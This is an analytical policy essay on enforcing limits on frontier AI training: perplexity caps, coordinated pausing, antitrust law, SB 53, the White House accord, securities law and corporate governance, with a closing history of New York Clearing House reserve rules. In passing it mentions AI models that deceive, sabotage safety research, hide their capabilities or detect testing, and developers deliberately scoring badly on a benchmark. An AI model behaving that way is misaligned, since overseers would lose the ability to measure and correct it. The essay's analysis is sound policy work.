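No one knows the lowest possible score either. All text is partly unpredictable, so the minimum is above zero, and Pachocki expects small improvements near it to bring large increases in ability. Going from 0.76 to 0.68 would remove half of the avoidable error if the minimum for OpenAI's code were 0.60, but only about a sixth if it were 0.30. Developers would find it hard to space out a series of limits without knowing which figure is closer to the real minimum.

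A limit would also give developers a reason to score badly. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Manheim's post, thinks a developer could easily raise a model's perplexity while barely harming the abilities it cares about. For example, the developer could make the model less sure of every guess without changing which guess it ranks first. If the typical probability of the right token fell from 50% to 45%, the score would rise from 0.69 to 0.80, and a model inside Pachocki's window would appear well short of it. An evaluator with access to the model could detect this by restoring the confidence and measuring again. Training a model to do badly only on text that resembles the test would be harder to catch.

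Manheim agrees that deliberately sabotaging performance on a known dataset would be simple, but he thinks most other plausible measures are easier to game. The fair comparison is therefore with tests like Firm A's 200 hacking tasks, whose results depend on how hard the testers try. Measuring log-perplexity doesn't require such effort. A developer can also calculate it during training and stop before reaching the limit, whereas it may discover a dangerous ability only after building the model. These advantages are much the same as those that make a simple leverage ratio attractive to bank regulators.

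Stein-Perlman, like Lifland, would rather cap the computing power available for AI research. He argues that if developers merely stop training bigger or better models, their researchers will keep discovering better methods, and progress will jump when the limit lifts or when someone steals those methods. A METR employee who posts as Tenobrus, quoted by thezvi and speaking personally, prefers a limit based on perplexity to one based on computing power alone, because much of the recent acceleration comes from using computers more efficiently. Both points seem right. A perplexity score reflects improvements in pretraining however a developer achieves them, but only once somebody trains a model.

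### An earlier scheme for pausing together

*Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) had already described how developers might stop together, in more procedural detail than OpenAI has offered. Under this proposal, developers test their most advanced models for dangerous abilities. When a model fails, its developer stops training it, does not release it and pauses work on similar models. When the other developers learn of the failure, they pause similar work, restrict access to similar models already on sale and hold back related research papers. The developers then investigate, add safeguards, and resume only once they meet agreed safety thresholds.

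Coordinated pausing differs from Pachocki's proposal in who has to stop. Under a common score, a developer that is behind can keep training until it reaches the limit, so the leader gives up the most. That counts somewhat in OpenAI's favour if it is the leader. Under coordinated pausing, when one developer's model fails a test, every developer with a similar model has to pause, but only after someone has built a dangerous model. Alaga and Schuett did not define "similar" or set a danger threshold either, and they called the threshold one of the hardest parts to get right.

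They describe four versions of the scheme:

- Each developer decides for itself whether to pause, and public pressure is the only sanction.
- Developers agree among themselves to pause under stated conditions. If they sign a binding contract, a developer that breaks it may have to pay damages.
- Developers hire the same auditor, which tests all their models, and agree to pause if any of them fails.
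- The law requires developers to run the tests and to pause after a failure.

OpenAI's pause in September 2026 fits the first version, since no arrangement obliged its rivals to follow. Pachocki's common limit would fit the second. The third, which relies on a shared auditor, looks more practical than it did in 2023 because METR now works with both OpenAI and Anthropic. But METR isolates its team at Anthropic from colleagues to protect the company's secrets, and a shared auditor must be free to tell one developer that another's model has failed. Alaga and Schuett suggest including that permission in every audit contract.

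They propose monitoring through whistleblower programmes and a third party with the right to read documents, attend meetings and interview employees. Either could work for a limit on log-perplexity, because the evaluator would mainly need the model, the agreed text and assurance that the company was not hiding a better model.

### Why competition law may stand in the way

Alaga and Schuett single out competition law as an obstacle. In the United States, the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts treat a bare agreement between rivals to produce less as one of the clearest violations. Developers that agreed not to train beyond a certain score would be agreeing not to offer customers a better product. They might face lawsuits from the government and from customers, who can recover three times their losses. A common limit costs each developer less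 because it knows that no rival will take its customers, but competition law is meant to prevent rivals from giving each other that assurance.

A concern for safety may not be a sufficient defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against the National Society of Professional Engineers, whose code of ethics barred members from competing on price. The society argued that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Court held that the society could not defend the rule by arguing that competition itself was dangerous.

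AI developers would have a better legal case if they presented the limit as a technical safety standard, since courts often weigh the benefits of such standards against the harm to competition. An agreement on how to calculate log-perplexity would probably be legally safe. Agreeing on the score at which everyone must stop is much riskier, especially if the companies that set the score also dominate the market. Alaga and Schuett think notifying developers through a third party could avoid some of the difficulty, but this would not help much if the developers had agreed beforehand to stop when told to, because that is still an agreement between rivals.

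Altman and Brockman's proposal may need an antitrust exemption, which their essay did not request. The White House Accord does not provide one, because a voluntary pledge cannot override a statute. Congress could pass an exemption limited to safety agreements. As a smaller step, developers could ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department currently intends to challenge a plan, but the letter would not stop customers from suing. European Union law exempts some agreements that promote technical or economic progress and give consumers a fair share of the benefit. An agreement to postpone better models would be hard to fit within that wording unless regulators counted the avoided harm as the benefit.

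A law that required every developer to stop at the same score, as in Alaga and Schuett's fourth version, would largely avoid the problem, because developers would be obeying the government and would not need to agree with each other.

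## Laws and public pledges that hold developers to their own rules

California has made a developer's own published rules enforceable against it, but no American law sets a score or level of ability at which every developer must stop. Laws on consumer deception and the sale of shares might have a similar effect to California's, since a company that publicly promises caution is also telling customers and investors what to expect.

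### California's duty to follow one's own framework

Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025). It applies to developers that have trained, or begun training, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its main duties apply only to those that also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

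Each of these large developers must publish a framework for catastrophic risk, roughly the risk that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to $1 billion in damage, in one incident. The developer must explain which capability thresholds and safeguards it uses and how it protects unreleased weights. The legislature did not set the thresholds or specify what must happen when a model reaches one, but a developer must comply with the framework it publishes.

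A developer that doesn't comply faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, according to a bill analysis for the California Legislature. Only the state's Attorney General can sue for the penalty. The Legislature cut the maximum from $10 million before passing the bill. Either sum is small for a leading developer. thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* puts Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion, and at that rate the company takes in $1 million about every eight minutes. The state could allege several violations at once, but the maximum penalties for even a hundred would total less than a day's revenue.

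A developer may also amend its framework whenever it likes. According to the legislation tracker PolicyRisk, if the change is material, the developer must publish the new text and a short reason within 30 days. Less than eight weeks after the act took effect, Anthropic dropped its promise to stop. It published its reasons along with the new text, which is all that the California act would have required.

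The act may not have covered that promise. As thezvi points out, Anthropic wrote a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy alongside it. If the act requires Anthropic to follow only the compliance framework, breaking the better-known scaling policy would not breach that requirement. The act would still bar Anthropic from making materially false statements about catastrophic risk, except those that were reasonable and made in good faith.

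SB 53 probably does more to expose a breach than to punish one. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state and send it confidential summaries of the risks from models they use internally. They may not retaliate against certain employees who report dangers, and those employees can sue on their own behalf, according to the law firm Steptoe. But the legislature removed contractors from this protection, so it probably doesn't cover embedded evaluators, who work for someone else. The rule on amendments also makes it harder for developers to rewrite their rules quietly. In the terms used earlier, the act raises *p*, the chance of detection, and perhaps *R*, what a developer loses by rewriting a rule, while the fine adds almost nothing to *S*.

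A law that holds developers to their own rules also gives their lawyers a reason to remove precise promises. A commitment to finish an evaluation every three months would have exposed Anthropic to penalties. A developer that only lists procedures it "may utilize", as xAI did, can hardly violate its own rules.

### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model and the first model the company treated as High in cybersecurity at launch (*GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card*, 2026). Five days later, and within six weeks of SB 53 taking effect, Fortune (2026) reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, believed the release had violated the act.

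The group argued that OpenAI's own framework required it to add safeguards against misalignment once the model was rated High in cybersecurity. These guard against a model that deceives people, sabotages safety research or hides what it can do. OpenAI appeared to have released the model without them. The company replied that the group had misread the framework, though it conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". It said the safeguards were required only for models that combined high cyber ability with the ability to work alone for long periods, and it believed this model lacked the second ability. It had explained this in the system card.

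OpenAI may have meant this when it wrote the framework, but outsiders had little chance of knowing that before the release. If the system card changed the framework's meaning, OpenAI amended its rule on the day the rule first applied. The act might allow even that, as long as a paragraph in a system card counts as publishing the change with a reason.

A court would also have to decide who benefits from an unclear rule. Judges usually interpret an ambiguous contract against the party that wrote it, but when a law imposes penalties, they tend to resolve ambiguity in the defendant's favour. SB 53 penalises developers for breaking rules they wrote themselves, so a court could take either approach. A court seems unlikely to settle the question over GPT-5.3-Codex, because the Attorney General does not appear to have taken any public enforcement action, though his office may have looked into the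 matter privately.

Private plaintiffs cannot sue for the act's penalties, so they have to sue under another law. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes a class action against OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. The plaintiffs sued under California's computer-fraud statute and also cited SB 53. They can point to an injury, whereas nobody has shown that GPT-5.3-Codex harmed anyone.

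### New York, Illinois and the European Union

The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature passed it in June 2025, would have banned developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated amendments that removed the ban and brought the act close to California's. From 1 January 2027, New York will mostly enforce developers' own rules too, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

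Illinois's SB 315 adds outside audits. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* groups it with the California and New York measures as a transparency bill that Anthropic supported. An auditor can tell the state whether a developer followed its framework, but the developer still writes the framework.

The European Union goes further than SB 53. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, and developers can follow a voluntary code of practice to show that they have done so. Under the code, a developer writes its own criteria for acceptable risk and agrees not to go ahead with a model that fails them. This resembles SB 53, but European regulators can also decide that the developer's criteria or safeguards fall short of the act, and can have a model restricted or withdrawn. The maximum fine is 3%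 of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Anthropic, 3% would be just over $1 billion, based on the revenue of $35 billion that thezvi gives for its year to September 2026.

### The Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities

The US government has so far relied on a promise. On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, also called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, with leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. According to the text in Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary*, each company will:

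- run "robust internal controls" that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and keep the models from hacking into systems
- empower an internal team to check that the controls work and that somebody fixes any problems
- hire an independent auditor or evaluator to check the controls from outside
- have an independent committee of its board oversee this work and receive the reports.

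None of the four commitments sets a capability threshold, and the only action required is to fix any problems that come up. A company could honour all four and still train and release any model it liked. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the signatories also did not agree on a common auditor or testing method. They did agree to meet regularly to set standards, and they accepted that turning the commitments into law over time may make sense.

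The accord has no sanctions. Trump called it "morally binding". The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that broadly welcomes the accord, asks who would decide whether a company's controls are robust, and whether a good audit would protect it from the government. It also asks what would happen if a new leading developer declined to join. Courts might treat the commitments as the standard of care that any competent developer should meet, including non-signatories, but that could take years of lawsuits.

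Cato makes a better case for the paperwork. If something goes wrong, the auditors' reports should help a court distinguish recklessness from an unforeseeable accident. A board committee that received a report about a dangerous fault would also find it hard to claim it didn't know.

### When a broken promise is deception

According to Cato, some people argue that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, can already enforce the accord because the companies made their promises public. Federal law forbids businesses to deceive consumers, even through claims that no law required them to make. Under the FTC's long-standing policy, a claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably and if it is material, meaning it is likely to affect what the consumer does.

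The FTC has used this power to enforce privacy policies, which were largely voluntary in the United States when it began doing so. In 2011 it accused Facebook of telling users they could restrict their information to friends while letting the apps their friends used collect it. Facebook settled without paying a fine and accepted an order, finalized in 2012, that barred it from misrepresenting its privacy practices and required outside assessments every two years for 20 years. In 2019 the FTC announced that Facebook would pay $5 billion for violating that order.

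The case is encouraging for anyone who wants to enforce a voluntary promise, but the fine came eight years after the accusation. The FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first deception of this kind. It must first obtain an order, and it can fine the company only if the company then breaks that order. In 2021 the Supreme Court also closed the quicker route the FTC usually took to win refunds for consumers in federal court. A developer that broke the accord now would therefore most likely be ordered to keep its word in future.

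The outside assessments did not help much either. The accounting firm PwC judged Facebook's privacy controls effective for the two years to February 2017, though Facebook had learned during that time that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained data on its users. An auditor that checks whether controls work as designed can miss that the design is poor, and the accord gives its auditors much the same task.

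The wording of AI pledges also makes them hard to enforce. Promises of "robust" controls or an "empowered" team are much harder to disprove than Facebook's claim, which was specific enough to be shown false. A company can also change its promise for the future, as long as it does so openly and doesn't mislead people who already relied on it.

Materiality may be easier to prove than it looks. Although few people choose a chatbot because of a board committee, Amodei has said that some customers prefer Anthropic because of its responsible practices. The FTC could cite that statement against the company if one of those practices turned out not to exist.

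All this assumes that the FTC wants to act. Trump named the Department of Justice, the FBI and the CIA as the agencies that would deal with misuse of AI, and Duball noticed that he left out the FTC. Cato worries instead that the executive branch could punish a developer it dislikes and overlook the same conduct by another, since the accord sets no bounds on enforcement.

### What Anthropic promised its shareholders

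Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November 2026, which gave many investors a legal interest in whether its statements are true. Anyone who bought shares in the offering can sue if the prospectus contained a materially false statement or left out a fact needed to keep it from misleading, and they do not have to prove that Anthropic meant to deceive. Investors can also sue over statements made since then, including blog posts about safety, but they must normally show that the company knew it was misleading them or was reckless about it, and that they lost money when the truth came out.

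Anthropic's prospectus contains far more warnings about safety than promises. The company writes, "We cannot assure you that we will achieve our Company Purpose" (quoted in Los Angeles Times, *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity*, 2026). It admits that its models may recognise when it is testing them, which limits its ability to assess their safety. It also expects its ability to measure alignment may decline (Nolan, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, 2026), and warns that new models could arrive too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them (CBS News, *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*).

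These warnings are unusually frank, but they also protect the company, because an investor who read that safety testing has serious limits can hardly claim to have relied on it being complete. On pacing, thezvi reads the filing as a refusal to slow down unilaterally. Anthropic told investors that it would admit embedded evaluators but that the other measures had to apply across the industry. The delay it announced on 30 November therefore went further than what thezvi thought the filing promised shareholders.

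Courts often dismiss claims over general assurances, which lawyers call puffery, because they think no reasonable investor would rely on such statements. In 2017 the federal appeals court that covers California rejected a suit by shareholders of Hewlett-Packard, whose chief executive had promoted the company's ethics code and then resigned for violating it. The court called such a code "inherently aspirational" and said that publishing it did not amount to a claim that everyone at the company obeyed it. A developer could make a similar argument about a safety framework full of words such as "aim" and "strive".

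Investors who sue over a company's statements do better when those statements can be checked. After an explosion killed 29 people at a Massey Energy coal mine in 2010, shareholders sued over the company's safety claims, alleging that its published accident rates were false. A federal court let the case proceed, and the company that had since bought Massey settled for $265 million. A warning can also mislead investors if it describes something that has already happened as only a possibility. In 2021 the federal appeals court that covers California let shareholders proceed on that ground against Google's parent, Alphabet, over a privacy flaw it had not disclosed.

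Anthropic has published at least one safety figure that could be tested in this way. In September it said that during a sample week in July, about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research went to safety work, according to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*. The draft prospectus gave no figure for safety spending, and a company that wants to avoid lawsuits will tend to leave such figures out.

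SB 53 may strengthen investors' case. A framework that a developer must follow by law is less obviously aspirational than an ethics code, so a false claim to have followed it looks more like a false statement of fact. Investors could also seek much larger sums than the state. At Anthropic's market value of around $1.3 trillion, a 5% fall would cost its shareholders $65 billion. Only those who bought while the false statement was affecting the price could recover anything, but even a small share of that loss would far exceed the state's $1 million penalty.

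Yet securities law compensates investors, who may not mind if a developer breaks its own limits. If Anthropic secretly restarted a delayed training run and the new model sold well, its shares would probably rise, leaving investors with no loss to claim for. Most of the people exposed to the extra risk would own no shares. Investors would have a case only if the share price fell when the breach was discovered.

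### What public-benefit status and the trust can compel

Anthropic is a Delaware public benefit corporation. Its certificate of incorporation, quoted by Willison (2026), commits it to "responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI for the long term benefit of humanity". Its directors must balance that purpose against shareholders' financial interests and the interests of other people the company affects.

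This protects a cautious board well. A shareholder who sued over the training delay would have to explain why directors may not give up some profit for a purpose written into the company's charter. It does much less to make a reckless board act carefully. Delaware courts accept a balancing decision if the directors were informed and had no personal interest in it, unless no person of sound judgment would have approved it. A board that released a risky model because it feared a careless rival would probably meet that standard.

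Only shareholders can sue to enforce the balance, so members of the public who own no shares have no claim, even if humanity's long-term benefit suffers. The shareholders suing must together own at least 2% of the company's shares or, in a listed company, shares worth $2 million if that is less. At Anthropic's market value, 2% is about $26 billion, while $2 million bought fewer than 19,000 shares at the closing price on 30 November. The listing has therefore made such a suit possible for many more people.

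Directors also have a duty to watch for serious dangers in the business. In 2019 Delaware's highest court let a shareholder sue the directors of Blue Bell, an ice-cream maker whose products had caused a fatal listeria outbreak, because the board had apparently set up no system to monitor food safety. An AI developer's directors could face a similar claim if they ignored model safety altogether. The accord's board committees should make that failure less likely. The duty to monitor doesn't specify how much risk directors should accept, though, and shareholders rarely win these cases.

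The Long-Term Benefit Trust has more direct power because it elects a majority of Anthropic's directors. It reached that majority in April 2026, according to Ewan Kingston, a business ethics professor. Since directors can replace a chief executive, the trust could in principle force a change of policy. But by thezvi's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic's founders collectively hold a single share that carries 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters, and together with employees they can overrule the trust. The trust will gain control once enough founders leave. Until then, it can probably restrain the founders only while much of the staff agrees with it.

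Public shareholders have little say over Anthropic's decisions. *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs* (Jarvis, 2026) reports that the company warns investors they may find it hard to replace directors. This would help protect a costly pause from investors who oppose it, but would also make it hard for investors to force one.

OpenAI's arrangement is somewhat firmer. Delaware's attorney general agreed not to object to the company's October 2025 restructuring on the condition that the safety committee of its nonprofit parent could halt a model's release. The attorney general could take OpenAI to court if it abandoned the terms. The committee is not required to halt a release at any particular threshold. Anthropic's trust has no power as direct as the committee's, apart from its veto over certain Risk Reports.

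### Amodei's five principles and their critics

In his November essay, Amodei asked Congress for a law that would take some of these decisions away from developers at or near the frontier. The table is based on the account of his proposals in Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026).

| Principle | What developers would have to do | What an agency could stop |
|---|---|---|
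| Risk assessment | Assess the risks of release, of training a new frontier model and of using it internally; disclose serious incidents | Nothing |
| Testing and auditing | Submit to tests and audits by the government or bodies it approves | Release, training or internal use that poses an unacceptable risk to society |
| Embedded evaluators | Give independent assessors nearly the access of an employee | Nothing |
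| Limit on self-improvement | Wait 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model helps to improve its successors | Use of the model for that purpose for longer, by extending the wait |
| Pacing | Meet safety and security standards that rise with a model's capability | Training or deployment of a model that falls short |

Embedded evaluators and risk assessments would mainly make breaches easier to detect. Unlike anything in SB 53, the waiting period would be a limit that Congress set and a company could not amend. Under the last principle, an agency could halt a model that didn't meet the standards for its level of capability, much as Anthropic once promised to halt itself. Amodei left others to define the levels and the standards.

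He wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas. He also wants to keep existing liability, so that a developer that complies with every rule could still have to pay for harm caused by its carelessness.

thezvi likes the principles but doubts that the information they produce would have much effect. He can't see how a law could specify a risk report that xAI or Meta would find hard to game, and he cites Anthropic's separate framework for SB 53 as evidence that even a willing company may write one document for the law and another for its own use. Embedded evaluators might catch the difference. Someone would still have to decide whether a report was good enough.

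Brivael Le Pogam, a founder of the AI video company Argil, objects to the regulator. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) relays his complaint that Amodei devotes pages to aligning AI but none to aligning the officials who would have the power to shut it down. He also thinks that regulating companies with large legal teams lets them write the rules and keep newcomers out.

His fear about officials is reasonable after the Fable 5 order, which the government has never fully explained. But the government issued that order in June without a statute like the one Amodei wants, which would hold officials to a clear procedure. The complaint about newcomers is weaker. The Decoder reports that the rules in a framework Anthropic published that month would cover only developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1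 billion a year on AI research. A small start-up would be exempt, though incumbents would still have the most influence over the details.

Freedom Bunker also doubts that China would accept a speed limit. Amodei thinks Chinese models are rarely more than six to 12 months behind those of leading American companies. If every 60-to-90-day wait set American progress back by that long, two or three waits would use up a six-month lead. The actual delay would be shorter because research would continue with older models, and Amodei also wants tighter controls on chip exports to slow China. The objection is still stronger against the waiting period than against the other principles, because testing a model before release takes much less time.

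Others think Amodei asks for too little. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to outlaw "superintelligent" AI permanently, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. Casar argues that if an AI is too powerful for people to control, slowing its arrival isn't enough. In practice the two proposals may be similar, because Amodei's agency could block such a system for as long as nobody could show that it was safe. That would depend largely on how strict the standards were and whether officials held to them under pressure. A permanent ban would leave officials less discretion, but Congress would have to define superintelligence clearly enough for a court to recognise it.

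Congress is unlikely to pass either soon. Duball reports that Trump still opposes federal legislation and that House Speaker Mike Johnson calls consensus "elusive". Some in Congress have instead tried to block state AI laws. If they succeed without replacing those laws, no American law will require a developer to follow its own framework.

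## Bank reserves and the New York Clearing House, 1853 to 1907

Competing firms can enforce a limit on one another without a law if together they control something each of them needs. In 1853 New York's banks set up the New York Clearing House to settle the cheques their customers wrote, and they later used it to press one another to keep more cash. The arrangement worked fairly well for the banks that belonged to it, but the panic of 1907 did most of its damage at companies that had refused the Clearing House's terms.

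### What the Clearing House did for its members

A bank that accepts a cheque drawn on another bank has to collect the money from that bank. In the early 1850s New York had about 60 banks, and every day each sent a porter round the others with a bundle of cheques and a pass book. The banks settled their debts only on Fridays. Some exploited the delay by owing small sums to thirty or more others and lending out that money. They borrowed enough on Thursday to settle on Friday, then repaid that loan on Saturday.

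The Clearing House replaced the porters' rounds with one meeting a day. Suppose Bank A brings cheques for $500,000 drawn on other members, and they bring cheques for $520,000 drawn on Bank A. Bank A settles with all of them by paying in $20,000. On the first day, 11 October 1853, members exchanged $22.6 million in cheques and needed only $1.3 million to settle them. Daily settlement also ended the Friday trick, because a bank that had lent too much had to find the cash the next morning.

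A bank outside the Clearing House could pay a member to clear its cheques. The member was then liable for those cheques as if they were its own, until the exchange on the morning after it gave notice that it was ending the arrangement. This gave the outside bank access to daily clearing, but no claim on the emergency loans that members made to each other.

### How a reserve ratio restrains lending

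Banks lend out most of the money that customers deposit and keep some of it as cash. The reserve ratio is

reserve ratio = cash reserves ÷ deposits

It measures whether a bank can pay its depositors today, unlike a leverage ratio, which measures how large a loss would wipe it out.

A bank with $100 million in deposits and $30 million in cash has a reserve ratio of 30%. If it must keep at least 25%, it can lend $5 million. Suppliers paid by the borrower, a builder, have accounts at other banks, so the money leaves through the Clearing House the next morning. The bank now has $25 million in cash against $100 million in deposits and must stop lending until more cash comes in. With a minimum of 5%, it could have lent $25 million.

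Cash in a vault earns nothing, so the limit costs money. At 6% interest, a company that lends 95% of its $100 million in deposits earns $5.7 million a year, while one that lends 75% earns $4.5 million. The first company can use some of the extra $1.2 million to offer depositors a better rate and take customers from the second. But if depositors ask for $10 million in one morning, the second company can pay them and the first cannot, unless it borrows or gets its own borrowers to repay at once.

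### The agreement after the panic of 1857

In 1857 so many people asked New York's banks for coin that the banks stopped paying it out. The state's superintendent of banks concluded that deposits were a greater danger to a bank than the notes it issued. He wrote that anyone who had said so six months earlier would have looked like a beginner. *Banking theories in the United States before 1860* records that he wanted to require the city's banks to keep a reserve of 20% against deposits. In 1858 members of the Clearing House agreed among themselves to hold coin worth at least 20% of their net deposits.

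The banks failed to agree on a related limit that year. A Clearing House committee proposed that members stop paying interest on current deposits, because a bank that pays interest has to lend more aggressively to cover the cost. According to *Banking theories in the United States before 1860*, an overwhelming majority was in favour, but a few members refused and the others could not persuade them. Presumably the majority did not want to stop paying interest while the holdouts kept using it to attract deposits.

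Congress soon made a reserve compulsory for many members through the National Bank Acts of 1863 and 1864, which created federally chartered national banks and required those in New York to hold 25% in coin or government notes. The Clearing House came to expect 25% from its state-chartered members too, but this was only a tacit understanding until it wrote the requirement into its rules in January 1908. It had adopted written rules on the minimum that members must charge customers for collecting out-of-town cheques nine years earlier, in 1899, with a $5,000 payment for a first violation and possible expulsion for a second.

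### Reports, inspections and sanctions

Members gave the Clearing House a weekly statement of their loans, deposits and cash, and it published the figures. The statements later showed the week's average and the position on the last day, which made it harder for a bank to look sound by borrowing cash overnight. In one week of July 1909, members together held cash equal to about 27% of their deposits, slightly more than required.

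A committee could examine any member's books and demand securities from that member. Two committees acting together could suspend a bank, and a majority of all the members could expel it. The Clearing House expelled four banks before March 1856, but it had no reserve agreement then, so those expulsions do not show that it would have expelled a bank for holding too little cash.

Emergency loans gave members another reason to cooperate. From 1860, a member short of cash could pledge bonds or the debts its customers owed it to a committee and receive loan certificates, at first for up to 75% of the value pledged. Other members accepted these certificates instead of cash at the daily settlement, so the borrower could keep its cash for depositors. *Close but Not a Central Bank* calls the certificates a tool much like a central bank's. *United States*, a case study of the panic of 1873, explains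 that if a borrower did not repay, the members divided the loss in proportion to their capital and surplus. Each bank could therefore lose money if another was careless.

The Clearing House could refuse certificates to a reckless member, but that threat was hard to carry out in a panic, when one failure might start runs on every other bank. It was more willing to punish members that would not help, and once suspended a bank for more than three months for refusing to share the burden of an emergency issue.

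Members also protected one another from public scrutiny. During the panic of 1873 they stopped making weekly statements for more than two months, because the figures would have shown depositors which banks were weak. This may well have prevented some runs, but it also kept outsiders from checking members' reserves when reserves mattered most.

### How the trust companies came to leave

Trust companies began as cautious businesses that managed estates. By 1900 they were taking deposits and making loans much as banks did. They had state charters and, unlike national banks, could legally own shares and property. They kept only about 5% of their deposits in cash, according to Moen and Tallman's *The Panic of 1907*.

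Trust companies also grew very quickly. Moen and Tallman (1999), in *Why Didn't the United States Establish a Central Bank*, put the assets of New York City's trust companies at $1.2 billion in 1907, compared with $1.36 billion for its national banks. *Private Sector Responses to the Panic of 1907*, also by Tallman and Moen, gives the national banks $1.8 billion, which would make the gap wider. Trust companies in the whole state had held less than $400 million in 1896, so those in the city must have at least tripled their assets, while the national banks grew by about 136%.

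The trusts had a fair reason to hold smaller reserves in ordinary weeks, because their customers wrote few cheques, only about 7% of the volume that the city's national banks handled. But their depositors could demand cash at any time, just as a bank's could, and in a panic many would.

In 1899 the Clearing House set conditions for trusts that cleared through its members. A trust had to have been in business for a year, to have passed an examination, and to report its condition every week. Bankers still resented competitors that could hold so little cash. On 11 February 1903 the Clearing House told these trusts to keep a reserve in their own vaults, equal to 5% of deposits from June 1903 and 7.5% from February 1904. From June 1904 its committee would choose a figure between 10% and 15%. Tallman and Moen describe many of the trusts as full members at that time, but the Clearing House wrote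 the rule for non-members.

Even 15% was well below what a national bank had to hold, yet almost all the trusts withdrew over the next two years. A hypothetical trust with $60 million in deposits and a 5% reserve shows why. It would have had to set aside another $3 million to $6 million, which at 5% interest would cost it $150,000 to $300,000 a year, a lot to pay for a service it used lightly. By withdrawing, it also gave up something more valuable than that service, its connection with the banks that made emergency loans, but New York had not had a major panic since 1893.

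The attempt to make trusts safer also meant that the banks knew less about them, because a trust that left the Clearing House no longer had to send weekly reports. In 1906 New York State required trusts to hold a 15% reserve, but only a third of it had to be cash, and the rest could be bonds or deposits at other banks. The law therefore required about as much cash as the trusts already held.

### October 1907

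On 16 October 1907 two speculators, F. Augustus Heinze and Charles Morse, lost heavily trying to corner the shares of a copper company. Depositors began withdrawing money from banks connected with the two men. The Clearing House examined one of these banks, Mercantile National, announced that it was solvent and offered it loans, but forced Heinze and Morse out. The runs on their banks stopped. Removing the managers was a more practical sanction than expelling the bank, because it punished the people responsible without frightening depositors.

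Two days after the corner failed, news spread that Charles Barney, president of the Knickerbocker Trust Company, was an associate of Morse. The National Bank of Commerce, a Clearing House member, still cleared Knickerbocker's cheques. It lent Knickerbocker money to meet the first withdrawals and on 21 October asked the Clearing House for a loan on Knickerbocker's behalf. The Clearing House refused because it kept its resources for members.

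The banker J. P. Morgan then asked Benjamin Strong, an officer of another trust company, to examine Knickerbocker's books. Strong could not tell in the few hours he had whether the company was solvent, and Morgan decided not to help. The National Bank of Commerce had meanwhile announced that it would stop clearing for Knickerbocker. Depositors rushed to Knickerbocker's offices on 22 October, and the company suspended payments around noon, after paying out nearly $8 million. It reopened the following March with $2.4 million in new capital.

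Knickerbocker's closure set off runs on other trusts, and Morgan changed his mind. He and the Clearing House banks quickly lent to the Trust Company of America, which had the worst of the new runs. The annual interest rate on overnight loans to stockbrokers jumped from 9.5% to 70% on the day Knickerbocker closed, and reached 100% two days later. The Clearing House did not arrange to issue loan certificates until 26 October.

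Between late August and mid-December 1907, New York's trust companies lost more than 36% of their deposits, while deposits at the city's national banks rose. Lending fell by nearly 37% at the trusts and grew by over 8% at the national banks. Moen and Tallman (1992) conclude in *The Bank Panic of 1907* that the fall in New York City's loans and deposits was confined to the trusts.

The harm spread to companies and to other cities. Frydman and Hilt, in *The Panic of 1907*, find that companies tied to the trusts that lost the most deposits did worse during the crisis and afterwards. *Interbank Networks and the Interregional Transmission of Financial Crises* shows that clearing houses in other cities were more likely to halt withdrawals or issue substitutes for cash if local banks had direct links to the New York institutions at the centre of the panic.

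### Did the limit fail?

A Clearing House member could reasonably say that the limit had worked, since members held more cash and frightened depositors moved money to them. Moen and Tallman (2000), in *Clearinghouse Membership and Deposit Contraction during the Panic of 1907*, find that members in New York and Chicago lost a smaller share of their demand deposits than non-members did. Some bankers had counted on this reward. In February 1907 James Stillman, president of National City Bank, urged a colleague to build up cash before the autumn. He wrote that if the bank could lend after trusts had suspended, "we will have all the business we want for many years".

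Panics were far too rare to discipline companies that relied on other people's reserves, even if each panic punished them. The trusts earned higher profits for more than a decade before October 1907, and some that suffered runs had done nothing scandalous. Frydman and Hilt find that the runs came partly from depositors' mistaken fears that their trusts were involved in the scandal.

The members' record is also weaker evidence for private enforcement than it looks. Federal law required the national banks to hold reserves of 25%, so nobody can tell how much cash they would have kept under the Clearing House's rule alone. Banks in Buffalo had a purely private agreement on the fees they charged for collecting payments. They kept to it for nearly nine years, until new banks that had refused to join undercut them, and in 1891 they released one another from it. New York's national banks could not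 respond to the trusts in the same way, because cutting their reserves to 5% would have broken the law.

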